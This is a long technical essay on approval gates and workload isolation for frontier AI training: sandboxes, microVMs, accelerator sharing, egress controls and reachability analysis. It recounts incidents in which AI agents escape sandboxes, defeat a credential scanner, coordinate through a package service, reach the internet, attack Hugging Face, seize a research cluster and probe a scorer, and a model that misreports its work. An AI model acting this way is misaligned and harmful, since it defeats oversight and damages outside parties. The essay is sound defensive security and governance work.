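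A harder problem is that OpenAI's guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. Feakins and colleagues argue that a safety case should follow a system from the start of development until its retirement. They criticise AI developers for concentrating on deployment and object to separate cases for separate phases, because decisions in one phase affect the others. They say an aircraft engine is safe largely because of how engineers designed it, and that a successful test flight is only part of the evidence. By that standard, a training case is useful, but its evidence and unresolved doubts should go forward to the internal-use gate.

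Safety cases can also become paperwork that justifies a decision the company has already made, which safety engineers call "paper safety". Feakins and colleagues discuss an objection from Greenblatt, an alignment researcher who would rather developers focus on collecting evidence. The objection is strong if the same team chooses the claims, runs the tests and writes the conclusion. Reviewers can make paper safety less likely by recording the strongest argument against approval and asking outsiders to examine particular claims.

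OpenAI has begun using outside assessors in this way. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training encouraged models to subvert their developers' intentions, whether strong tests can elicit this behaviour, whether it has happened in internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. METR will assess alignment and monitoring for OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that they will have less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged.

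### When an approval lapses

Reviewers approve a particular checkpoint in a particular configuration, and engineers may change both the next day. Repeating the full review after every change would be impractical. But if no change ever voided an approval, a team could pass the gate with a weak version and then improve it.

The operator can avoid both problems by linking each claim in the safety case to the conditions that support it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* partly does this. The company records why a model's risks are acceptable, along with foreseeable conditions under which that justification may no longer hold. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that a material change in a model's abilities, or a new integration that raises its risk, also requires an update.

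| Change | What reviewers need to examine again |
|---|---|
| Any further training | Abilities, behaviour and monitorability |
| New tool, data source or connection | Possible damage, and behaviour with the new access |
| A safeguard or monitor removed or replaced | Every claim that depends on it |
| More agents or longer sessions | Behaviour and monitoring at the new scale |
| A new group of users | Misuse, and the strength of the safeguards |
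| A serious incident or a more effective test | The claims that the new evidence contradicts |

As with job labels, the control plane can enforce many of these limits if software can read the approval. The approval might contain a digital fingerprint of the weights, the permitted tools, the versions of the safeguards, the maximum number of agents and an expiry date. The control plane would refuse to start a job that didn't match. An expiry date matters because the evidence can become outdated even if the job stays the same. For example, testers may find a better way to draw out an ability that the model always had.

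Some changes shouldn't void earlier approvals. Removing a tool or reducing the number of users usually lowers the risk, although removing a tool that the monitor depends on would not. The effect of a small amount of further training is harder to judge. It may leave most abilities unchanged, but reviewers can't know that from the size of the change. If the system passes a short set of tests, they could temporarily approve it for low-risk work while they repeat the rest.

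Withdrawing approval from one model can also affect others. If the first model wrote another model's training data or graded its answers, the second model may already have learned the first one's mistakes. OpenAI wants its training process to identify all such uses so that researchers can remove the effects. Without a record of these uses, an operator could stop the original job but miss the other models it affected.

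Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have proposed a different trigger, which would require companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set level of capability, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The level would depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity also wouldn't change if someone gave the model a new tool or disabled a monitor. A capability trigger could therefore add a gate but couldn't replace the rules in the table.

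### Models that OpenAI held back

OpenAI's experience with a long-running model shows how a company can reverse an approval. The model was a general-purpose system that had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry. OpenAI allowed limited, monitored internal use, then found failures that its tests had missed. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 2026) describes these failures.

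In one internal evaluation, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model quickly. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, but the contest's instructions called for a public submission on GitHub. The model spent about an hour finding a way past the sandbox and then made the submission. Earlier models had given up. In another case, the model got past a credential scanner while trying to obtain other systems' private solutions. Each step could look acceptable on its own, so controls that checked one action at a time were poorly suited to a model that could work for days.

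OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It trained the model to remember instructions over long sessions, gave users a better view of the model's actions, and added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session. It then replayed a small set of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. In one of the missed cases, the model tried to stop every process it had permission to stop on its machine, but the attempt timed out.

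OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards over the next several weeks. The replay was good evidence that the repairs worked on known failures but weaker evidence about unknown ones, because OpenAI had chosen situations it already understood, and a model doesn't always repeat its behaviour in a replay. Restoring limited access was therefore more defensible than returning to unrestricted use.

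GPT-6.1 Astra failed at a later gate. OpenAI cancelled its planned release in September 2026 after internal tests showed that it had regressed from GPT-6 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal (quoted by thezvi) that the model was more deceptive about what it had and hadn't done, pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes reached for outside tools when doing so might be unsafe. A newer model can fail a test that its predecessor passed, which is a good reason to require a new approval for each version.

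OpenAI hopes to use the same base model for further reinforcement learning. That is reasonable if the faults came from the later training, but the operator would need to test that assumption. The new models should at least take the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed, along with new versions of those tests that they haven't learned to recognise.

A company can also delay a model before pretraining starts. Anthropic postponed pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks and said the decision was independent of any security incidents. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 in response to the network escape, resuming only after it had investigated and added blocks in two independent layers. A gate needs to allow for both precautionary delays and halts after incidents, since an operator may have good reason to wait before anything has gone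 wrong.

### Whether internal use needs its own gate

Some company procedures still concentrate on release. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers models deployed externally, but covers those in internal use only "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model circumvents oversight. OpenAI's later three-stage process is broader. The case for a separate internal gate is strong because staff can give a model access that most public users can't, perhaps even to the systems that train its successors. By the time of a review just before release, the model may have had months to do damage inside the company.

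The main objection is that some failures appear only in use. OpenAI concludes this from its experience with its long-running model, adding that rare failures may take a long time to observe. If reviewers demand proof that a model will never fail, they may block the use that would give them evidence. Internal use is also an incomplete test of public use because OpenAI's researchers do different work from most customers.

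Limited internal use answers much of this objection if the operator treats it as an experiment. If a model completes 3,000 sessions without a serious failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000 at the 95 percent confidence level, even if the sessions are representative and the monitor detects every failure. At that rate, the 800,000 sessions in the earlier example would produce about 800 failures. The clean record could justify a somewhat larger trial, but it would be poor evidence for giving the model to everyone.

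The early trial should also exclude irreversible actions. OpenAI quickly closed its model's unauthorised GitHub submission, but other contestants had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries cited it.

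## Isolating workloads on shared machines

Once reviewers approve a workload, the machine that runs it has to restrict it to the approved tools, data and connections. The same machine may also run other workloads, and how well it separates them depends on what they still share. Isolation methods range from permissions within one operating system to separate racks of computers. Stronger methods leave less shared between workloads and usually cost more.

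### Processes and containers

The *kernel* is the core of an operating system. It controls the memory, drives and network, and a program must make a *system call* to use them. The simplest way to run an agent's command is as an ordinary process on the host, with permissions that limit which files it can open. The command runs at full speed but shares the kernel with everything else on the machine.

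*From fork() to Fleet* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a talk about the kind of sandboxes Bhardwaj works on at OpenAI, describes two ways a process can gain too much power. If it becomes root, the administrator account, it may be able to read secrets such as login keys. If it exploits a flaw in the kernel, it can also read other processes' memory. Even without a flaw, a command that starts too many processes can use up the machine's resources and stop everyone else's work.

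A *container* adds restrictions but keeps the same kernel. Linux gives the processes inside it a private view of files, networks and other processes, and caps their processor time and memory. A filter can also block system calls that the program shouldn't need. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020), a paper by Amazon engineers, describes this filter as the most important security boundary in a container. The filter is hard to set because programs vary widely in what they need. A trivial program needs 15 different system calls, while a typical installation of Ubuntu Linux needs 224. An agent may install and run almost anything, so a strict filter will sometimes block a legitimate tool until an engineer changes the rules.

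Containers add very little overhead. In *The True Cost of Containing*, Young, Zhu and colleagues (2019) timed a simple system call at 0.29 microseconds inside a container and 0.22 outside one. Creating and removing a container took about a second. The weakness is the shared kernel, where a single flaw could expose the host and every other container on it.

### A second kernel in software

gVisor, an open-source system from Google, puts another kernel between the container and the host. This kernel, called the Sentry, runs as an ordinary program without the real kernel's privileges. It intercepts the workload's system calls and handles many of them itself, while a helper program opens outside files for it. In the version that Young and colleagues tested, the Sentry offered programs 211 of Linux's 319 system calls but needed only 55 from the host, and a filter blocked the rest. The host's kernel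 is still shared, but an attacker who found a flaw in the Sentry would control only a restricted process and would need another flaw to take over the host.

How much gVisor slows a program depends on what the program does. gVisor's *Performance Guide* reports no slowdown for pure computation, because the program's instructions run directly on the processor. But Young and colleagues found that simple system calls took at least 2.2 times as long as in an ordinary container, large downloads 2.8 times as long, and opening and closing a file outside the sandbox 216 times as long. At those speeds, opening and closing files 100,000 times, as a large software build might, takes about 0.24 seconds in an ordinary container and 52 seconds in gVisor. Keeping the files in the Sentry's own memory cuts that to about 3 seconds. Start-up is only slightly slower, since creating and removing a container took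 1.12 seconds with gVisor and 1.01 seconds without it.

gVisor has improved since these measurements. Ant, a Chinese financial technology company, got the overhead below 1 percent for 70 percent of its applications on gVisor and below 3 percent for another 25 percent, according to *Running gVisor in Production at Scale in Ant* (2021). *Releasing Systrap* (2023) then announced a faster way for gVisor to intercept system calls. Ant's applications may not resemble a coding agent, which opens many small files, so an operator should time its own tasks before choosing. OpenAI appears to use gVisor for ChatGPT's code environment. When the blogger pncnmnp had ChatGPT print the environment's start-up messages in 2026, the first came from gVisor.

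### Lightweight virtual machines

A *virtual machine* (VM) has its own kernel, and processor features stop that kernel from controlling the host. A workload that takes over its VM's kernel therefore controls only that VM. The VMs on a host still share the host's processor, memory and kernel. They also depend on a *virtual machine monitor*, the host program that starts a VM and imitates its drives and network cards. A flaw in the monitor, or in the host kernel's code for running VMs, could expose the host and every VM on it.

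Lightweight VMs, or *microVMs*, reduce that risk by using a smaller monitor. QEMU, a general-purpose monitor, has more than 1.4 million lines of code, while Amazon's Firecracker has about 50,000 and imitates only a handful of devices. Amazon also confines each Firecracker process to 24 system calls, so taking over the monitor isn't enough to take over the host. Kata Containers, an open-source project, runs containers inside lightweight VMs and lets operators keep their usual container tools.

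Ordinary VMs take seconds to start. Agache and colleagues report that Firecracker starts running the application's code in less than 125 milliseconds and adds about 3 megabytes of memory per VM. QEMU, which Kata Containers used at the time, added about 131 megabytes. For 1,000 sandboxes, the added memory would total about 3 gigabytes with Firecracker and 131 gigabytes with QEMU.

Operators can hide even a short startup delay by starting some VMs in advance. The number they need is the job arrival rate multiplied by the VM startup time. Beam's training averaged about forty attempts a second, so giving each attempt a new microVM would require a reserve of about five. If each VM took three seconds to start, the reserve would have to be about 120.

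Disk and network speeds drop more. Firecracker handled about 13,000 small disk reads a second on a drive capable of more than 340,000, and its network connection carried about 15 gigabits a second, compared with 44 for the host alone. Its developers expected to improve both. Memory is also harder to share, because the host relies on each VM to release what it isn't using. Bhardwaj would accept these drawbacks and start with microVMs, arguing that engineers can often speed up a slow system but a company can't undo a security breach.

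A VM does not determine where a workload's traffic may go, so an agent can leak a secret through an open connection without escaping the VM. Red Hat Developer's *Why your AI agent needs two sandboxes* (2026) sets up the same coding agent with three kinds of protection: a Kata VM with no application-level egress filter, a sandbox with strict egress rules but no VM, and both together. To test for leaks, a nearby server records any data the agent sends it. Docker's sandboxes for coding agents also combine the two protections, giving each session its own microVM and sending its traffic through a proxy on the host, according to Cloud Native Now's *Containers Became the Unit of Speed*.

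### OpenAI's rule after the July breach

Before July 2026, OpenAI ran each training or evaluation run in its own container environment, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Early disclosures suggested that these containers weren't at fault. The Stack reported in July that the agents had got out through a package service they were allowed to use.

According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, on July 9 two agents separately gained root access to the virtual machine around their sandbox. The container boundary had failed, although one of the agents still faced two more barriers to the internet. Network controls stopped it from connecting directly, but it got out through the package service.

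OpenAI now requires high-risk or untrusted model code to run in virtual-machine sandboxes with two independent layers of network controls. Its August 18 rules treat all model-written code as untrusted, so the protection applies even if nobody suspects a particular model.

How much the new rule helps depends on how many runs share a VM. If twenty containers run inside one VM, an agent that gains root there can reach all twenty runs. Giving each run its own VM limits the exposure to one run. Amazon's Lambda, a service for running customers' short programs, originally gave each customer a VM and separated that customer's programs with containers. It now gives every program its own microVM, partly because containers had forced a choice between security and compatibility.

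OpenAI's testers later found ways to escape microVMs, and the company contributed fixes to the Linux kernel, gVisor and Kata Containers, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*.

### Dedicated hosts and separate hardware

If a model might escape a VM, the operator can limit what else runs on the host. A *dedicated host* runs one workload, or only workloads from one zone. Any other workloads on the host of an agent that escapes its VM then have labels similar to its own, and the host doesn't hold, for example, the company's source code. Dedicated hosts still share networks, storage and the control plane with the rest of the facility, and a flaw in the control plane could expose all of them.

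Separate hardware removes most of those links by giving each zone its own racks, switches, storage and control plane. The zones may still share a building, a power supply, staff and the software they install. A flaw in that software could exist in both zones, but an attacker would need a way to reach each one.

Neither method slows a program down or makes it use more memory. The main drawback is idle capacity. In Lambda, Amazon promises customers' programs up to ten times the resources a server has, because few of them are busy at once. This works only if the programs are unrelated, and Agache and colleagues warn that workloads from the same application tend to behave like a single workload. Sandboxes in the same training run are likely to be busy at the same time, so an AI operator gains less from putting them on the same server and needs unrelated jobs to use the idle capacity, but a dedicated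 host excludes some of those jobs.

### Sharing accelerators

Isolation methods designed for ordinary processors don't always work with accelerators. Firecracker, from Amazon's cloud division AWS, didn't support any accelerators when it launched. Containers can use GPUs, but usually through a driver in the host's kernel. That driver is large and privileged, and a flaw in it could expose the host.

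*Time-sharing* lets several jobs take turns on one accelerator. The driver gives each job its own range of memory addresses, but the jobs share the whole chip, including its memory. A flaw in the driver could let one job read another's weights, and a serious fault in one job could crash the others. Two busy jobs each run at about half the chip's speed at best, since switching between them also takes time. Time-sharing mainly reduces unused capacity rather than isolating jobs, so it best suits jobs that could safely share data anyway.

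Hardware partitioning gives each job a fixed part of the chip. NVIDIA's *Multi-Instance GPU* can divide a GPU into up to seven partitions, each with its own processing units, memory and section of cache. This protects jobs from each other's faults and heavy use, and makes it harder for one job to read another's data. The partitions still share the chip's firmware, power and connection to the host. A flaw in the firmware or the host's driver could expose every partition.

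Partitioning also wastes some capacity. Splitting an 80-gigabyte A100 seven ways gives each job about 10 gigabytes and leaves an eighth of the memory unused. Ten gigabytes is enough for a small classifier, but Beam's one terabyte of weights would fill about a hundred of these partitions. Partitioning is therefore more useful for the small models around a frontier model, such as monitors, than for the frontier model itself.

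*Whole-device assignment* gives one VM direct control of an accelerator. The driver can then run inside the VM, so a flaw in the driver no longer directly exposes the host's kernel. A separate hardware unit limits which parts of the host's memory the accelerator can reach. The job runs at nearly full speed, but no other job can use the device, even when it is idle. Short of giving each job its own machine, this is the strongest way to stop one job from affecting another through an accelerator. The main remaining danger is that a job could alter the accelerator's firmware and affect the next job on that device.

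### Protecting the model from the host

*Confidential computing* is meant to stop someone who controls the machine from stealing weights. While a program is using data, it keeps that data encrypted or otherwise inaccessible to the host. Some recent processors can protect a VM's memory this way, and NVIDIA's H100 and later data-centre GPUs can extend the protection to the accelerator.

The hardware also produces an *attestation*, a signed record of the software that is running. An operator can use it to control access to the weights:

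1. The operator stores the weights in encrypted form and keeps the key on a separate service.
2. When a job starts, the processor and accelerator measure their firmware and software, then sign the results with keys that the manufacturer built into the chips.
3. The key service checks the signatures and compares the measurements with an approved list.
4. If they match, the service sends the key to the protected VM, which decrypts the weights.

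A dishonest administrator who altered the software would get no key, and copying the host's memory would yield only unreadable data. The job still shares the physical machine with the host, which can stop it at any time. A flaw in the chip or in the approved software could expose the weights. The slowdown comes largely from encrypting data as it moves between the processor and the accelerator. A job that loads its weights once and then computes for hours slows down less than one that constantly moves data between them.

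None of this protects the host from the model's actions. If a model in a protected VM writes a harmful command and the harness passes it on, the command does the same damage as one from an unprotected VM. Attestation confirms which model and software are running, but not that the model will act safely. Confidential computing can also make monitoring harder, because the host can't inspect the job's memory. The operator then has to put the monitor inside the protected software or watch the job's outgoing text and traffic.

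### Why large training jobs resist sandboxing

A sandbox normally protects one machine and controls few connections, but a large training job runs on thousands of accelerators that constantly exchange data. They use *remote direct memory access*, which lets a network card read or write another machine's memory without involving that machine's kernel. This makes the exchange fast but bypasses the layer where containers and gVisor enforce their rules.

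Sending the traffic through a microVM's virtual network card would restore control but make the traffic far too slow. The AMD node described earlier has eight 400-gigabit cards for traffic between GPUs, or 3,200 gigabits a second in total. Firecracker's 15 gigabits a second is less than half a percent of that. The figures come from different machines, but better software is unlikely to close a gap that large.

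Operators can instead give the job whole nodes and let it use the accelerators and network cards directly. They can then enforce the boundary in the interconnect, where switches or network cards outside the job's control assign it to a private partition and drop traffic to or from any other. Within the partition, network cards also require a key before they allow access to a region of memory, but the job's nodes have to exchange those keys to work together, so an attacker who took over one node could probably read or corrupt data across the whole job. Training nodes should have no access to the system that manages the partitions, because a flaw in that system could expose other jobs too.

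These limits matter less if the trainer never runs the model's code. In Beam's training, for example, that code ran in the separate fleet of sandboxes. Normally only the model and the trainer need large numbers of accelerators, so the tool environment can run in microVMs on ordinary computers that are not connected to the interconnect.

If an agent escapes one of those microVMs, it reaches a computer that holds other sandboxes but no frontier weights. It would still need a way through the harness or the network to reach the trainer. The grader, which scores the model's work, may have to run the model's program to test it. It should run the program in a sandbox too, and return only a score to the trainer.

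Separation has drawbacks here as well. If a sandbox crashes halfway through a task, the operator loses the GPU time the model has already used on it. Some tasks also need an accelerator in the tool environment, as when OpenAI's long-running model entered a contest to train a small language model. The operator can assign whole accelerators to those sandboxes and keep them off the interconnect, but each task must then fit on one machine.

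### Cleaning a node before it changes zone

Moving a node between zones can be risky in either direction. If the node leaves a zone that handles valuable weights, copies may remain on its drives or in memory. If it leaves a zone that runs untrusted code, an agent may have left behind a program that could attack the next workload.

Deleting the old job's files isn't enough. Amazon replaces a Lambda host's entire software image even for routine updates, because its engineers found it extremely difficult to keep many machines consistent by changing them in place. An AI operator can use the same approach when a node changes zone:

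1. Remove the node from the scheduler, stop its jobs and cancel its credentials.
2. Erase the local drives, or destroy the keys that encrypt them.
3. Reset the accelerators and cut the power long enough to clear all memory.
4. Check the firmware on the motherboard, accelerators, drives and network cards, and replace any that doesn't match an approved version.
5. Install a new system image from a trusted source, then give the node an identity that is valid only in its new zone.

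Firmware is the hardest part, because changes to it persist after a new system image is installed, and altered firmware could misreport its own state. Attestation helps on devices that support it. For other devices, the safest choice is never to move a node from a zone that runs untrusted code to one that holds valuable weights.

If cleaning takes an hour, a node that changes zones every day loses about 4 percent of its time, and one that changes every week loses 0.6 percent. The delay wastes much more compute time when a training job is waiting for a replacement node, because an hour's wait could leave most of Beam's 6,144 GPUs idle, losing about 6,000 GPU-hours. The operator should therefore either run only jobs from the training job's zone on its spare nodes or keep a few clean spares ready.

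Sandboxes need their own cleaning rules. Lambda reuses a microVM for repeated calls to the same program, so data can persist between calls. Agache and colleagues give the example of a counter that keeps rising from one call to the next. In AI training, leftover data could let one attempt pass information to another. Using a new microVM for each attempt prevents this, provided that it starts from a clean disk.

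Bhardwaj describes a system that gives each sandbox a clean, writable copy of a standard disk image and stores only the blocks that the agent changes. Deleting those changes leaves the standard image untouched. The system can also save the changes and restore them on another node, so that a long task can continue after a breakdown. But this would bring back anything harmful that the agent installed. A saved disk should therefore keep the labels of the workload that produced it, even if the new node is clean.

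### Methods for each risk tier

In tier 3, the right isolation methods depend on which score put the job there. A job that scores 3 for both action and loss needs the protections in both rows. Misuse has no row because isolation does little to prevent it. A harmful answer leaves through the same connection as a harmless one. The table allows gVisor for model-written code only in tier 1, where tests have found that the model has little ability to attack other systems.

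| Risk tier | Model-written code | Accelerators | Node changing zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | gVisor or a microVM | Time-sharing or partitions, among jobs with the same labels | Erase drives, reset accelerators, install a new image |
| 2 | A microVM for each job | Partitions for small models, whole devices for others | The same, plus firmware checks |
| 3 for action | A new microVM for each attempt, on dedicated hosts without frontier weights | Whole devices, with training on separate nodes | Full cleaning, and no move to a zone with valuable weights |
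| 3 for action, by a model that has escaped microVMs in tests | MicroVMs on separate hardware with its own storage and control plane | Whole devices on separate hardware | No change of zone |
| 3 for loss only | None allowed | Whole nodes in a private network partition, with confidential computing where practical | Full cleaning, with proof that the drives are empty |

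## Closing direct and indirect routes to the internet

Even a perfect microVM doesn't limit where a workload's traffic goes, so the operator also has to control *egress*, the traffic leaving a workload, a zone or the facility. Blocking direct connections is easier than closing indirect routes, which the agents in the July 2026 breach used to get out.

### Direct connections

To contact a website, a program asks a name resolver for the site's numerical address and then opens a connection to that address. A firewall checks the connection against a list of rules and either passes or drops it. Under *default-deny egress*, the firewall drops every outbound connection that no rule permits. Passing everything except known bad destinations works badly against a persistent agent, which needs only one useful destination that nobody has blocked.

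Even a short *allowlist*, the list of permitted destinations, can permit more than the operator intended. Websites that use the same hosting company often share an address, so a rule that permits the address permits all of them. A permitted site may also let visitors store files or run programs. On May 26, 2026, OpenAI agents that could browse through a controlled web service also wrote to Hugging Face and used it to reach other sites, according to OpenAI's technical report on the July breach. The boundary failed to limit what the agents could do on a site they were able to visit. OpenAI found no link between this incident and the July breach.

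A *gateway* can enforce narrower rules. All outgoing traffic must pass through it, and it opens the outside connection on the workload's behalf. It can therefore check the site's name as well as its address, permit downloads while refusing uploads, and log each request under the workload's identifier. Most web traffic is encrypted, so the gateway has to decrypt it to apply the finer rules. An attacker who took over the gateway could then read or redirect everything that passed through it.

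Firewalls can run on the workload's own node, but an agent that takes over the node can switch them off. A *cluster perimeter* enforces firewall rules on separate equipment around a whole group of machines. The machines have no public addresses and can send traffic out only through the perimeter's gateways. One wrong setting in the perimeter could expose every machine inside, so it works best in addition to the rules on each sandbox.

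An *air gap* physically disconnects a system from the internet, so staff use drives to carry software and data in and results out. This removes the risk of a misconfigured firewall, but the drives become an indirect route to the internet. Two weeks after the breach, Alspach (2026) reported in *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* that security experts think tests of the models with the strongest hacking abilities may need an air gap. According to QbitAI's *OpenAI开始断网训练最强模型* (2026), OpenAI considers complete physical isolation unworkable for now because it relies on outside services to run and monitor its experiments. Specialists disagree about whether the extra safety would justify the burden.

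### What a workload can really reach

A firewall rule governs one connection, but an agent can combine several. To see the difference, an operator can draw the facility as a graph. Every workload, service and outside destination is a point, and an arrow runs from one point to another if the first can send the second data or requests. A workload's *direct reach* is every point one arrow away. Its *real reach* is every point it can get to by following arrows, however many it takes:

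reach(w) = all points at the end of some path of arrows that starts at w

A *transitive path* is an indirect route of this kind to a forbidden destination.

The cyber test in the imaginary facility's contained-execution zone needs software, so it may contact the package store. That store also supplies software to the coding assistant in the internal-use zone.

| From | To | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
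| Cyber test | Package store | Request software |
| Package store | Internet | Download new packages |
| Package store | Coding assistant | Supply software |
| Coding assistant | Approved websites | Read documentation |

The firewall correctly drops any direct connection from the cyber test to the internet, and an inspector who tried one would see it blocked. But the test can connect to the package store, and through it can reach the internet, the coding assistant and the approved websites.

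A package store that works as designed fetches only packages, so it gives an agent a route to the internet only if the agent can misuse the store or take it over. The operator can allow for this by counting the controls that would have to fail along each path. The *distance* from a workload to the internet is the lowest count on any path. Suppose the direct path crosses two firewalls, one at the sandbox and one at the perimeter, while the path through the store depends only on the store's software working as designed. The direct path has a count of 2 and the path through the store has a count of 1, so the distance is 1. Adding a third firewall to the direct path would cost money without increasing the distance.

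Removing the arrow from the store to the internet gives more protection. A separate program, the importer, can download packages and copy them into the store, which then needs no outside connection. But the importer must take its list of packages from staff. If it took requests from the store, there would be an arrow from the store to the importer, and the cyber test could again reach the internet through the store and the importer.

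If the test could alter the store's contents, it could still reach the internet indirectly by leaving a tampered package or a message for the coding assistant, which has outside connections. Giving workloads read-only access to the store adds one control to this route, and giving each zone its own copy of the store removes the route.

Every additional service an agent can contact gives it another possible route to the internet. If six services each have a 5 percent chance of containing a usable flaw, and the flaws are independent, the chance that at least one has such a flaw is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26 percent. The real chance per service may be higher than 5 percent. Business Standard reports that OpenAI kept a few connections for metrics, logging and authentication after the breach, and that its own testers later found weaknesses in almost every one of these services that gave them limited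 internet access. It is therefore safer to assume that an agent can use all the connections of any service it can contact.

Software can calculate these paths from the control plane's rules and repeat the calculation whenever a rule changes. Keeping the graph complete is harder. InfoCom cites an OpenAI security engineer who wrote in September that training needs many kinds of tools and resources, and that thousands of researchers build and alter the environments. The graph should also include any new network connection that a workload's credentials would let it open.

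### The Hugging Face incident

The July breach followed an indirect route similar to the one in the example. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit software flaws, with the models' usual safeguards off. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and a smaller part came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use. The agents ran in separate sandboxes without direct internet access, but they could install software from Artifactory, OpenAI's internally hosted package service. Artifactory had internet access so that it could download packages.

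The separation between runs failed before agents reached the internet. On May 12, an agent in a training run left a note in Artifactory, the package service, asking other agents for a missing file. Others found the note and left their own, and the service became a message board. The agents didn't need a software flaw to create this first board, because OpenAI had given them shared credentials that let them write to Artifactory. By May 26, agents had also used Artifactory to reach the internet. An internal team noticed the messages and the internet access at about that time, but the leaders who responded to a later outage didn't understand the significance of either.

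OpenAI had two more chances to stop the activity in time. On June 27, an alert led responders to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory as a message board and a way into other parts of the network. On-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. On July 4, heavy use by the agents made Artifactory unavailable, and the investigation showed that someone had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, removed the shared credentials from new workloads, blocked known weaknesses and rebuilt it. Cyber tests resumed on July 7.

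The rebuilt package service came online early on July 6. Less than two days later, agents reached the internet through it again. OpenAI had repaired particular weaknesses, but the sandboxes could still contact the service and the service still had its outside connection, so every arrow on the path remained in the graph.

A second message board appeared on July 8. METR investigated the episode with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and reported on August 26 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Between July 10 and 13, agents found Hugging Face users' credentials that were already public and used them to get into the company's systems. They ran code on 41 of the workers that process its datasets, gained administrator access to at least one server and downloaded four private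 code repositories. They went from running code on one worker to high-level control across several clusters in less than 13 hours.

One agent also took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing platform, and used it as a base for the attack. The customer had left the application open to anyone on the internet, and Modal said its own platform had not been compromised, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Agents stored stolen credentials and other material in an account at a company that OpenAI calls Organization 1. Alspach reported a total of four affected services in July, while Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) listed Hugging Face and four others in August.

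Meanwhile, agents turned back towards OpenAI's own network and gained administrator control of a research cluster. On July 19, an alert about that activity led OpenAI to investigate, 11 days after the agents had regained internet access. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI linked the attack to the agents on July 20 and announced the link the next day.

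The test itself put unusual pressure on the boundaries. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives a similar explanation. Most of the agents already had an answer that would have passed, but they carried on because they had read about a stricter scorer, which OpenAI wasn't using. An operator can reduce this pressure by removing impossible tasks and giving agents a way to stop, but it can't know in advance that every task is solvable.

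### OpenAI's redesigned network

OpenAI first responded on July 20 by blocking all outgoing traffic from the sandboxes. It also cut the private links between the sandboxes and the web service, and removed Artifactory from the environment. The technical report describes a permanent design that addresses each boundary that had failed.

| Boundary that gave way | Control that replaced it |
|---|---|
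| Sandboxes had no direct internet access, but a service they used did | High-risk workloads may have neither direct nor transitive access |
| The network rules had a way around them | Independent controls at the sandbox and around the cluster |
| Agents with control of a cluster could add network connections | Workloads and services can't change their own boundaries |
| Agents in separate runs could meet in a shared service | OpenAI isolates, restricts or replaces the remaining services |

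All research clusters can now connect only to destinations on an allowlist. The restrictions also cover cloud systems and private links that could provide another route to the internet. A high-risk workload can use only a cached internet service, and only if its task needs one. Under the August rules, other research workloads could use live pages with OpenAI's case-by-case approval.

Two layers of control are worth having only if they fail independently. If each would miss one attempt in 100 and their failures were unrelated, both would miss about one in 10,000. If both used the same faulty allowlist, they would together miss one in 100. The layers therefore need different software, separate administrator credentials and, as far as possible, separately written rules. In the graph, OpenAI wants every high-risk workload to be at a distance of at least 2 from the internet.

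The rule against workloads changing their own boundaries addresses the last stage of the incident. Once agents controlled the research cluster, they used its cloud credentials to create new entry points from the public internet, which may have exposed a small part of OpenAI's internal systems. Because the cluster could reconfigure its own perimeter, the perimeter offered little protection at that point. Permission to change it has to sit in a separate system that no workload or shared service can control. According to EdexLive's *Rogue AI threat*, OpenAI now expects its boundary to hold "even when agents make sustained, sophisticated attempts to breach it".

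That is a much better standard than assuming agents will respect the boundary, but setting a standard does not ensure that it is met. On September 20, two months into the redesign, a misconfigured name resolver gave a model in training a way out. In November, OpenAI described perimeters that cut the whole cluster off from the internet. Since OpenAI also needs outside services to run its experiments, this probably means that models have no route out, not that the cluster has no outside connections. Every remaining connection needs the scrutiny that the package service should have had.

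### An offline copy of the web

OpenAI removed live internet access for all frontier models during training. Agents that will browse the web for customers practise instead in an "offline world", a large collection of web pages that OpenAI has indexed and stored, together with simulated sites. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reproduces the company's October 23 announcement, which says models can still learn to search, browse and use applications there. Engadget reports that OpenAI also considers live access unnecessary for most evaluations.

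A request in such a system works roughly as follows:

1. The agent enters a search or a web address in an ordinary browser.
2. The sandbox sends the request to the offline service, which is the only destination it can contact.
3. The service looks for a stored copy and returns it if there is one.
4. If there is no copy, the service returns an error.

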